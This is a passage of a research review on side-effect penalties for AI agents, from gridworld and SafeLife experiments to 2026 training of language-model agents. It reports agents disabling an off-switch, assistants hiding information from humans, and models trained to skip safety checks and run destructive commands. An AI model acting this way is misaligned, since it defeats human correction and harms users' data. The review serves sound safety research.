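Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, measure side effects by what other agents lose. Their agent finishes its task before the others act. At its last step, it receives an extra reward of

γ × α × (average value of the final state to the others)

where α sets how much the others count and the average covers the agent's uncertainty about who they are and what they want. This reward also gives the agent a reason to help. To discourage harm without rewarding help, the designer can cap each value at what it was in the starting state.

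This approach can account for a broken vase on the other side of the planet, because the vase's owner loses something even if the agent does not. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared it with a plain agent and with an agent that considered only how well it could do the others' tasks itself. The latter is similar to the future-task reward, but without the reference agent. Each entry below gives the extra steps taken by the agent and by the next user of a shared kitchen.

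| Task | Plain agent | Considers its own abilities | Considers the next user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, next user cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, next user cannot finish | 1, next user cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, next user cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut task, the next user has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected. An agent that considers only its own abilities just cleans it, which would be enough for the agent itself. In the salt task, a tall agent puts the salt on a shelf that the next user takes longer to reach. In the cookies task, switching on the oven early saves the next user two steps.

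The weight α matters as much here as λ does elsewhere. In another test, five agents with access to different rooms might later need a key. With α at 1, the agent left the key where 40% of them could get it. With α at 5, this rose to 80%, and at 25 the agent carried the key to a distant spot that all five could reach. In a crafting game, raising α too far made the agent put so much effort into helping its successor that their average reward fell.

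Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent that guesses wrong about what others value could cause harm. The agent may also put off finishing its task to avoid a penalty at the end. In addition, there is no generally accepted way to compare one agent's rewards with another's. In these tests, the agent saw the whole state and mostly knew exactly what the next user wanted.

### Changing what other people believe

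An action can also do harm by changing what somebody knows. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective does not ask for. A robot that moves your dishes leaves you with a false belief about where they are, or not knowing where they are. True beliefs can do harm too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob wrongly believes both that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. A virtual assistant corrects only the first belief, so he goes to the mall and catches a disease.

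An agent's actions can also change what it knows. For example, a robot might clear a table by throwing things over its shoulder and lose track of them. If AUP uses the agent's beliefs, it can penalize this loss, because the robot can no longer fetch the things as easily. But AUP also penalizes gains, so a robot with only one chance to look into a cupboard could be penalized for looking. In both cases, the calculation leaves out what anyone else knows.

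Klassen and colleagues extended the reward from *Be Considerate* to include other people's knowledge. The value of a final state to a person now also depends on the person's history of observations, because people act on what they have seen. They tested this in a kitchen where the robot sees everything but the human cannot see into closed cupboards or watch the robot. The table shows the change in the human's reward.

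| Situation | Plain robot | Robot assumes the human sees everything | Robot considers what the human has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wants the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human wants the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Human wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Expired food in a cupboard | −8 | −8 | 0 |

In the first three situations, the plain robot puts everything in the nearest cupboard. The robot that assumes full sight chooses the cupboard most convenient for someone who could see inside. The third robot gives up 4 units of its own reward to put each item back where the human expects it.

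In the wet-floor example, the plain robot knocks over the warning sign, and the human slips. The robot that assumes the human can see everything also knocks over the sign, because a person who could see the water would not need it. In the expired-food example, the considerate robot closes a cupboard door so that the human does not find the food and eat it. This helps the human only by keeping them ignorant, and most people would presumably prefer a warning.

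Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalizes a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward, so the robot is not penalized for a harmless lie. They wrote the possible human policies by hand, and they say that realistic models of belief would have to allow for people who forget things or fail to draw conclusions. In an earlier workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, they suggest that the robot could simulate the person under many possible reward functions. This assumes that the robot knows what the person can observe and that both have equivalent actions.

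A blanket penalty on hiding information would also have drawbacks. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares the human's goals but must learn what they are. They say that an action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but tell the human more. They prove that even the best assistant must sometimes interfere, for example because it can convey something more important through its choice of what to hide.

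An assistant may hide information to learn a human's preferences from the resulting choice, but this incentive disappears if the human can state those preferences directly. Stating preferences would not obviously help if the assistant hides information because the human makes more mistakes when given more information. In their experiments, Emmons and colleagues found that assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere, even though interfering destroyed information the human could have used.

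### When looking cannot be undone

Looking behind the curtain carried no penalty and did no harm, but some observations have consequences. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and a test may use up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) examines whether language-model agents notice when an observation removes an option.

Under the study's artificial time-travel rule, an agent may read records and then travel back once to change the past, but whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that people forget to load 70% of the time. The agent can go back and load it, but not if it has already read a photo showing that the head was left behind. Reading the photo therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. The agent still has to read a different record, which names the gate where the troupe should gather.

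Zhang built 60 such worlds. In 30 of them, the agent should not read one record, the trap. In 15, it must read a record that locks nothing it needs, and in the other 15, it should read a record even though doing so locks something. A solver calculates the best possible chance of success after every choice. Each of five models played every world 12 times under each version of the instructions. The table covers the 30 worlds with a trap, where the best policy succeeded 91% of the time.

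| Model | Read the trap | Succeeded | Read the trap, with notes | Succeeded, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 4% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 12% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 81% | 39% |

The note under each record stated which fact reading it would lock. A vaguer note under every record, saying only that reading it could make some changes impossible, worked about as well for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. With that note, they read the trap in 1% to 6% of episodes. Giving the same reminder once, as part of the rule, removed only a third to a half of their trap reads. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did not improve with any reminder.

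Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule but not to have applied it in time. When the trap had locked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it. Sonnet attempted it in 39% of such cases, but nearly always said that it would fail. In one world, Haiku correctly worked out that acting at once would succeed with probability 0.6 and that an unfavourable record would make success impossible. It then read the record anyway, which lowered its probability of success to 0.3. These models could not have solved the problem just by reading less, because some worlds required them to read the useful records, which they did in 89% to 99% of episodes in those worlds.

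A side-effect penalty is unnecessary in these worlds, because an agent that planned correctly for the task reward alone would leave the trap unread. The results therefore measure planning, and only in worlds where the rule spells out the downside of looking, which is rare in real situations. The rates also depend on the rule's wording. When Zhang paraphrased it, Sonnet read the trap 21 percentage points more often and Luna less often. A Claude model drafted and checked the worlds, and no human has yet validated them independently.

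Zhang suggests that a warning attached to each tool might work better than one in the general instructions, but did not test this on real tools. In another 2026 benchmark, by Kovalenko and Redchych, hints about effects in software functions' documentation made no measurable difference.

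## What have experiments with side-effect penalties found?

Most experiments with side-effect penalties date from 2018 to 2020. They compared baselines and deviation measures closely, but in nearly all of them the agent could see everything it might damage. Only one of the small test worlds checked whether a penalty registers a delayed effect.

### Delay in the gridworlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent could earn 1 for its task, and a score that it never saw subtracted 2 if it caused a particular side effect:

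- Options: pushing a crate into a corner.
- Damage: bumping into a pacing person.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise shut the agent down after two steps.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
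| AUP (stepwise baseline, all changes, rollouts) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, initial-inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (initial inaction, losses only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
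| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Correction tests whether a penalty catches delayed effects, because disabling the off-switch doesn't affect whether the agent is running until two steps later. Without inaction rollouts, AUP disabled the switch. This version also learned by trial and error, while the other AUP agents planned with a perfect model, so the missing rollouts may not be the only cause. But it passed the other four tests, and a one-step comparison would be expected to miss a delayed effect. The length of the rollouts made no difference as long as they covered the relevant events.

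A pass in Correction is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that never moved would also pass. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best possible outcome is to leave the task unfinished.

Offset also involves a later breakage, because a vase that the agent puts back on the belt falls off the end. But the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to put the vase back, so the agent can pass Offset without foreseeing the breakage.

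The 2019 revision of the relative reachability paper by Krakovna and colleagues compares three baselines and three deviation measures in three worlds. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the conveyor-belt vase world, so these worlds mainly tested whether a penalty caused new problems. Only the third world, which has a crate like the one in Options, required the penalty to improve the agent's behaviour.

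Relative reachability and AUP passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline and rollouts. With the starting-state baseline, both took the sushi away from the customer. With the initial inaction baseline, most versions put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability without discounting still passed all three tests, because it doesn't penalize lifting the vase, which is reversible. Unreachability failed the crate test with every baseline.

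These are best-case results because Krakovna and colleagues used the hidden score, which a designer would not normally have, to choose the penalty weight for each method and world, and took the outcomes of inaction from a perfect model. They always used rollouts with the stepwise baseline, so their results do not show what the rollouts contributed. They ran the off-switch test with only the other two baselines, because their way of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic world.

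*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tested the future-task reward in 2020. In these experiments, the vase stood still on the shortest path, and the coin puzzles gave the agent an incentive to push boxes into places where they would stay stuck. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode, except in the sushi column, which shows how often the agent interfered.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2-coin puzzle | 3-coin puzzle |
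|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. The neural network could handle it, but the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent without the extra reward. None of these worlds contains a delayed harm. The paper discusses its main example of delayed harm, the open front door, only in theory.

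### A world where small disturbances spread

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that change by fixed rules. A living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and all other cells die or stay dead.

The SafeLife agent moves around this grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. Its task may be to create patterns on blue squares, remove red cells or just reach the exit. Green patterns often stand in the way, and the agent is neither rewarded nor penalized for destroying them. Some boards also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

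*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives an example in which the agent places a single living cell beside a stable green group. The group collapses within a few steps, and the board loses four of its seven green cells.

SafeLife's standard measure of side effects accounts for delayed harm. After the agent's last action, the simulator runs the board for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square contains a green cell. It does the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted, then measures the difference between the two results. The score is 0 if nothing was disturbed and 1 if every green cell was destroyed. Because the measure averages over the 1,000 steps, a green group that collapses halfway through counts only half as much as one destroyed at the start, though most patterns settle much earlier.

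*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the 2020 paper that applied AUP to SafeLife, follows this approach, but the only comparison it describes is at the end of the episode, so its scores may leave out damage that was still spreading then.

SafeLife is hard to predict, but the agent can see nearly all of the board. In the AUP experiments, it saw a window of 25 × 25 cells centred on itself, which would cover 92% of a standard 26 × 26 benchmark board. The edges of the board wrap around, so the missing cells are always the farthest away. Burden and colleagues used boards of at most 15 × 15, which fit inside the window. The AUP paper lists partly observed environments as untested.

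### AUP on SafeLife

The gridworld version of AUP used up to 30 random auxiliary goals. SafeLife has billions of states, far too many to learn values for such goals. The 2020 experiments therefore began with 100,000 random steps, used to train a neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number. This number was the reward for one auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to predict how well it could pursue that goal, then 3.9 million steps learning its task with the AUP penalty.

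The main comparison was with an agent trained without a penalty, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method. A third agent used PPO with a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, easy | higher | 28% | similar damage, less reward |
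| Removal, easy | about the same | about 75% | much less damage, less reward |
| Creation, more green cells | lower | 63% | less damage, less reward |
| Creation with spawners | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in every task and earned more reward than PPO in two of them. Two other agents did less well overall. A deep Q-network, another standard learner without a penalty, eventually overtook AUP's reward on the easy creation task but did very badly with spawners. A version of AUP with a random auxiliary goal, calculated directly from the image, cut side effects by about half with spawners but only slightly in the other tasks.

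One suggested explanation for the surprising increase in reward is that the AUP penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. With spawners, the AUP agent also took only 67% as many steps per episode as PPO. Burden and colleagues found that longer episodes tend to do more damage, so shorter episodes may explain some of the reduction in damage. They cannot explain all of it, because on the boards with more green cells, AUP took about 780 steps per episode to PPO's 472 and still did less damage.

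How much AUP reduces side effects is uncertain. On the easy creation task, AUP's side effects were 28% of PPO's in the main comparison but just over half of PPO's in a separate sweep with the same settings. Results also varied between sets of boards. In most runs, the agents trained on eight boards and were tested on those same boards. AUP's side effects increased with the number of training boards but stayed below PPO's.

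The penalty weight λ rose gradually during training, to 0.1 by default. In the sweep, a final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights made it stop moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one worsened the results, although extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. The cause of this reversal is still unclear.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, called the draft a proof of concept that AUP can scale with little overhead rather than a thorough comparison with competing methods. Another noted that several of the main results overlapped heavily. Reviewers also asked for a comparison with reachability penalties, but the published version does not include one.

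### What happens to reward as λ rises?

Wainwright and Eckersley had already measured the tradeoff between reward and safety under the simple penalty. Each entry below lists the share of the task completed, then the damage to green cells.

| λ | Creation | Removal | Creation with spawners | Removal with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.76, 0.27 | 0.48, 0.27 | 0.76, 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.48, 0.33 | 0.70, 0.21 | 0.39, 0.22 | 0.70, 0.23 |
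| 1 | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.70, 0.19 | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.29, 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26, 0.13 | 0.49, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.07 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.10 | – | – |

On boards without spawners, raising the penalty weight λ gradually reduces both the damage and the agent's task performance. In the creation task, λ = 1 cuts the damage by 40%, and the agent completes about an eighth less of its task. On boards with spawners, the agent's performance collapses as λ rises, because the penalty counts every random new cell as a deviation.

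The penalty also causes interference. In the removal task with spawners, setting λ = 0.5 raised the disturbance to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The agent destroyed spawners to keep the board closer to its starting state, just as the gridworld agents with a starting-state baseline took away the sushi.

Wainwright (2020), in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, announced a public benchmark on Weights & Biases, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes finer sweeps, again with SafeLife's own impact penalty and not AUP. It scores agents by

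75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length ÷ 1,000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps in the episode. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. In pattern creation with spawners, every agent in the sweep scored below 0. Agents could earn a moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but never both.

The severity of this result depends on the weight of 200 given to side effects. The averages that Wainwright and Eckersley report for the same task at λ = 0 give a score of 36 + 3 − 54 = −15. With a weight of 100, the same agent would score about +12. The sweep therefore shows that the agents' work was not worth the damage when side effects are weighted at 200.

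In pattern removal with spawners, most agents had positive scores, and small penalty weights (λ) made little difference to reward or safety. Above a λ of about 0.35, reward fell quickly, and side effects soon dropped to almost nothing because the agent had stopped doing the task. No setting in between worked well, since safety improved only after reward had fallen, and over part of the range both got worse. This abrupt change supports Lindner and colleagues' warning about lowering λ from a high starting value.

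The threshold of 0.35 does not hold across all experiments in this environment. In the earlier experiments, agents at λ = 0.5 still completed 70% of a similar task, although they took nearly 1,000 steps. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020), agents with a weight of 0.3 failed to learn the removal task on changing boards and caused hardly any side effects.

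Miret and colleagues tried to avoid the collapse by training a second agent only to prevent side effects. The task agent then incurs a penalty when its action probabilities differ greatly from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on creation tasks with static boards could guide a new agent through removal tasks on changing boards, where the new agent did much better than with the ordinary penalty. This shows that the notion of safety can transfer between tasks, but not that an agent can be both safe and useful on the changing boards, since the nearly idle agent still did very little damage. The safe agent also learned from SafeLife's own side-effect signal, which a designer would have to replace outside the simulator.

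### Fragile and robust patterns

Navigation is the SafeLife task closest to a test of delayed harm. The agent must reach the exit through either green oscillating patterns or yellow random ones. The immediate effects are similar, but the yellow patterns soon regrow and erase all trace of the agent, while the green ones may collapse or spread chaotically. An agent has to look beyond the first few steps to choose well.

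The agents did not learn to do this at any penalty weight. In the 2019 experiments, 64% of runs without a penalty reached the exit. That share fell to 6.7% at λ = 0.1 and 3.4% at λ = 0.2, while the damage to green cells rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.75. In the sweeps described by Weights & Biases, larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the damage remained substantial, and no agent reliably chose the yellow route.

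These sweeps also varied the discount factor γ, in the hope that more patient agents would find distant exits, but this had only a weak effect on the overall score. That is poor evidence that discounting is harmless when harm is delayed, because a longer horizon helps only if the penalty distinguishes lasting damage from damage that soon heals. A penalty based on comparison with the starting state doesn't distinguish them, since both kinds of pattern keep changing anyway. The agents also navigated poorly. Those in the 2019 experiments had no memory and often walked in circles when they met an obstacle.

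In pattern creation, the experimenters kept γ at 0.97 because a low γ makes the task easier to learn. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue square and loses them if the cell dies. If a new cell dies after 20 steps, making it is worth 3 − 3 × 0.97²⁰, or about 1.4 points, at γ = 0.97. At γ = 0.999 it is worth only 0.06, so an agent that is still learning has little incentive to add cells. However, a low γ also shrinks every penalty that arrives late.

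### Follow-up work

There seems to be no published independent replication of the AUP results on SafeLife. The benchmark's page, Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, lists AUP and relative reachability among ideas users could try next.

Burden and colleagues tested in SafeLife whether more capable agents become safer without any penalty. When they increased PPO's training from 5 million to 30 million steps, its pass rate on levels rose from 68% to 71% and its side-effect score fell from 0.32 to 0.24. For a deep Q-network, the pass rate rose from 4% to 30%, but the side-effect score also rose slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. PPO did the most damage in episodes where it earned a middling reward, perhaps because it had learned only part of what to do, so a partly competent agent may be more dangerous than one that fails completely.

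Later methods have borrowed parts of AUP but have not settled the questions about delay. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative changes, the choice that made AUP fail the off-switch test in 2019. Overman and Bayati point out that AUP has no principled way to set λ for a desired level of safety. The abrupt collapse in SafeLife makes this a serious practical problem. They did not use SafeLife to test their own rule for adjusting λ.

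### Separating delay from hidden state

AUP without rollouts missed an effect only two steps away in the Correction gridworld, yet it reduced damage in SafeLife. This is probably because the agent kept more of its options in Correction. There, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so waiting hardly changed what it could do. In SafeLife, a disturbed green pattern often collapses before the agent can save it, so the agent's options shrink as soon as it disturbs the pattern, and the value function can learn to predict this loss.

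If this is right, the SafeLife results support AUP for harm that the agent can no longer prevent, at least when the harm follows quickly. They provide little evidence about harm that the agent could still stop or harm 60 steps away, and even less about hidden state. The published scores combine quick and slow damage, so nobody can tell from them which kind AUP reduced.

An experiment could vary hidden state and delay separately by adding a delay to the example of the vase behind a curtain. The robot now saves 1 unit of reward by brushing past a shelf, which holds a vase in four rooms out of ten. If there is a vase and the robot brushes past, the vase wobbles and later falls. The experimenter sets the delay before the fall and independently chooses whether a screen hides the shelf. The screen also hides the broken pieces, so that changing the delay doesn't change what the robot learns.

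The penalty for a broken vase, multiplied by λ, is again 5. The table shows the expected penalty for taking the shortcut when the robot has perfect inaction rollouts and γ = 0.97.

| Steps until the vase falls | Robot sees the vase | Screen hides the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The shortcut is a mistake in every case, since the expected damage without discounting is 5 or 2. But the robot takes it whenever the penalty is below 1. With a delay of 30 steps, the robot avoids the shortcut if it can see the vase but takes it if it can't. This failure appears only when the vase is hidden and the harm is delayed, so testing either condition alone would miss it.

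The comparison should include a robot without a penalty, AUP with and without rollouts, relative reachability and the future-task reward. Each penalty needs a version that uses the true state, one that uses a correct belief and one that learns its own model. Half the rooms could let the robot steady the wobbling vase, which would test the explanation for the conflict between Correction and SafeLife.

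All episodes should have the same length and continue until every vase has had time to fall. In the final score, the experimenter should count the damage without discounting and report it separately from the reward. The experimenter should also choose λ in other rooms, publish results for the whole range of λ, and repeat the training many times, because AUP's results varied so much between sets of boards.

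Which vases the learning robot breaks would then indicate the cause. If it does well at short delays but breaks visible vases that fall late, the problem is its forecast or its discount factor, and a rerun with slower discounting in the rollouts would show which. If it breaks hidden vases even when they fall immediately, it has underestimated how many shelves hold a vase, and a better forecast would not help.

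## Do penalties make language-model agents more careful?

The agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife learned everything from rewards. A language-model agent starts from a model already trained on a huge amount of text, and it acts through software tools that can send emails, change files or delete databases. Further training can reward or penalize how it uses those tools. The main 2026 experiments of this kind penalize specific harms that a program can detect, whereas AUP penalizes any change in what the agent could achieve. The closest descendant of AUP for language models is Overman and Bayati's rule, which accepts scores from any source in place of Q-values and tunes λ while the agent runs.

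### Comparing attempts within a group

The main experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that needs no learned value function. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a total reward. Training then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from them.

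When the reward depends only on the outcome, an agent trained with this method cannot learn a rule that has no effect on success. An agent that settles a billing dispute by phoning people outside business hours gets the same reward as one that waits until morning, and it may succeed more often.

### Penalizing a forbidden action when it happens

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a second signal to the outcome reward. A program checks every action against fixed rules. It penalizes only the action that breaks a rule, and it gives credit for meeting an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. The method rescales the rule signal and the outcome reward separately so that neither dominates. When every attempt fails, the agent can still learn from differences in how many rules each attempt broke.

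Li and Shi's most realistic test was TerminalBench, where the agent types commands into a real command line inside an isolated container. The program penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, five times with each kind of reward.

| | With the penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
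| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The penalty cut violations by more than four fifths, and the agent did not achieve this by doing less. But the agent solved only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so we cannot tell from this test how much success a capable agent would lose by giving up destructive shortcuts. On simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, which the agents could solve, the share of episodes without a violation rose from near zero to almost 100%, and success remained high.

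Li and Shi draw four rules for designing such penalties from their experiments:

- Penalize a specific action that a program can detect, not a lack of progress.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Give a credit for the correct action as well as a penalty for the wrong one.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the correct action early in training, and that it cannot satisfy the rule by a trick.

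The last rule matters because training can only reinforce what the agent already tries. In one test, agents could write to a protected file only after reading an access list and requesting permission. If they skipped a step, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The agents never tried the required steps, so every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After a single demonstration, training reached a 100% success rate.

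Other evidence also favours showing the agent what to do. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, first trained small models on good examples of tool use. They then trained some models to suppress verified bad actions, such as deleting something without asking, and others on more good examples. Suppressing bad actions did no better than training on more good examples on any test with new tasks or tools. The bad actions came from prepared records, not the agent's own attempts, so the result does not contradict Li and Shi's. The models also partly lost the habit of asking for confirmation when they used unfamiliar tools.

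### How a penalty can teach an agent to do nothing

An agent can most reliably avoid a penalty on actions by not acting. Li and Shi tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When they trained Qwen3-30B with only a penalty for failed steps, its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for good steps prevented this in one of three runs, while the versions with credits and no penalty kept solving problems in every run. In SafeLife, AUP agents also stopped moving when the penalty weight λ was too high.

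The agent can also collapse when the rules have little to do with its task. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, an agent trained with a general rule about confirming before risky calls stopped making those calls within a few rounds of training. Rules from the airline's policy avoided the collapse, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained on the outcome alone. The agents still had difficulty working out which permitted change the customer wanted, which no general rule specifies.

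In Li and Shi's customer-service test, the agent did worse when a learned judge replaced the fixed rules. The model judged its own actions and flagged every violation, but about 6% of its alarms were false. After training on these judgments, the agent averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never succeeded. With fixed rules, it averaged 0.38 violations and a 33% success rate, though the success rate varied widely across the three runs.

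### A hazard that only a check reveals

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a command is usually harmless but does serious damage when a hidden condition holds. The danger is not apparent from the command alone, unlike the danger of dropping a database.

In one of these tasks, a user asks the agent to retire three old pricing tables. In nine episodes out of ten, nothing depends on the tables, but in the tenth they contain 1,126 approved prices that exist nowhere else. The agent can delete them all with a single call, or it can first use a tool that reveals the problem and then copy the prices to a safe place.

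This task comes from SafeTask, a benchmark of 1,295 tasks in which a hazard is present in 12.4% of episodes on average. Dong and colleagues also adapted CAPE-Bench, a set of pairs of tasks that differ only in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file, and set its hazard rate to 10%. Checking lowers the reward in both benchmarks but does no harm, unlike the irreversible observations in Zhang's time-travel worlds.

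Dong and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, and all three became less safe. On SafeTask, the agents did damage in 79% to 92% of hazardous episodes before training and in at least 99% afterwards. They had learned to skip the few checks they used to make.

GRPO's behaviour was the correct response to the reward, because Dong and colleagues kept only SafeTask tasks in which acting directly earned 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe method. In terms of the earlier choice between acting, checking and abstaining, the average harm was too small to justify a check. However, a user who fears rare disasters would reject the behaviour that came from maximising average reward.

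### Why a larger penalty did not help

Multiplying the penalties by 8 should have made checking worthwhile. The median penalty was originally 0.7 and 12.4% of episodes contained a hazard, so the increase would add about 0.6 to the expected loss from acting directly. That is twice the largest advantage that acting directly had before. Yet the agents still did damage in 94% to 96% of hazardous episodes, compared with 98% to 99% when the penalties were multiplied by 4. Even where damage fell, the agents did not check more often.

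This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a hypothetical group of ten attempts, the agent acts directly in nine and checks first in one. Acting directly earns 1, or −1 if the agent meets a hazard, and checking earns 0.7. The table shows the advantage of each kind of attempt.

| Group | Acts directly, no harm | Checks first | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt causes harm | +0.33 | −3.00 | – |
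| One attempt causes harm and earns −1 | +0.39 | −0.12 | −2.97 |
| One attempt causes harm and earns −8 | +0.35 | +0.23 | −3.00 |

A larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, so the harmful attempt's advantage barely changes. In a group of ten, no advantage can be below −3, however bad the attempt. In a group without harm, the one attempt that checks gets the full −3 even though its reward is only 0.3 lower than the others', so rescaling penalizes checking as heavily as serious harm.

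With a hazard rate of 0.1, 39% of these groups contain no harm. Averaged over all possible groups, the check's advantage is −1.2 with the original penalty and −1.0 with the larger one. Training therefore discourages checking under both penalties, even though checking is worth more than acting directly under the larger one (0.7 versus 0.1 on average).

Larger groups weaken this effect because a smaller share of them contain no hazard. Dong and colleagues used groups of 32. At SafeTask's median hazard rate of 8%, about 7% of these groups would contain no hazard. They acknowledge that a larger penalty could make checking the better choice if training used the original rewards, but they report no GRPO run without the rescaling. Their results therefore count against larger penalties only within GRPO.

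A version of GRPO that used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a limit on the rate of harm did hardly any better on SafeTask. The agents still did damage in 97% to 99% of hazardous episodes.

### Giving the worst attempts more weight

Dong and colleagues replace the average reward with the entropic risk:

entropic risk = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average of e^(β × reward))

where β is a negative number that sets how strongly the agent avoids bad outcomes. They use −2. Since β is negative, e^(β × reward) grows exponentially as the reward falls, so the worst outcomes dominate. If the reward is certain, the entropic risk equals the reward. Despite its name, a higher value is better, because it is the certain reward that a person with this aversion to risk would accept in exchange for the gamble.

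In the invented example with the original penalty, acting directly has an average reward of 0.8 but an entropic risk of only about 0.08. Checking scores 0.7 on both measures. An agent therefore acts directly if it maximises average reward and checks if it maximises entropic risk.

Their training method, tail-aware post-training (TAP), applies this idea to the rescaled rewards. Without rescaling, TAP becomes less cautious as training makes the attempts in a group more alike. When Dong and colleagues removed the rescaling, the share of hazardous SafeTask episodes in which damage occurred rose from 67% to 72% for Qwen3-8B, from 82% to 91% for OLMo-3-7B and from 57% to almost 100% for Gemma-3-4B.

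Each entry below gives the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent did damage, followed by the percentage of hazard-free episodes in which it completed the task. The cautious prompt is an instruction to the untrained model to check that an action is safe before changing or deleting data.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | Cautious prompt | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6, 96.7 | 85.5, 96.2 | 99.7, 99.7 | 66.5, 99.0 |
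| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8, 88.2 | 80.0, 86.9 | 99.3, 98.9 | 81.6, 94.1 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9, 95.9 | 70.5, 97.2 | 99.0, 99.5 | 56.9, 94.8 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2, 64.8 | 35.5, 72.3 | 86.3, 85.9 | 0.0, 94.9 |
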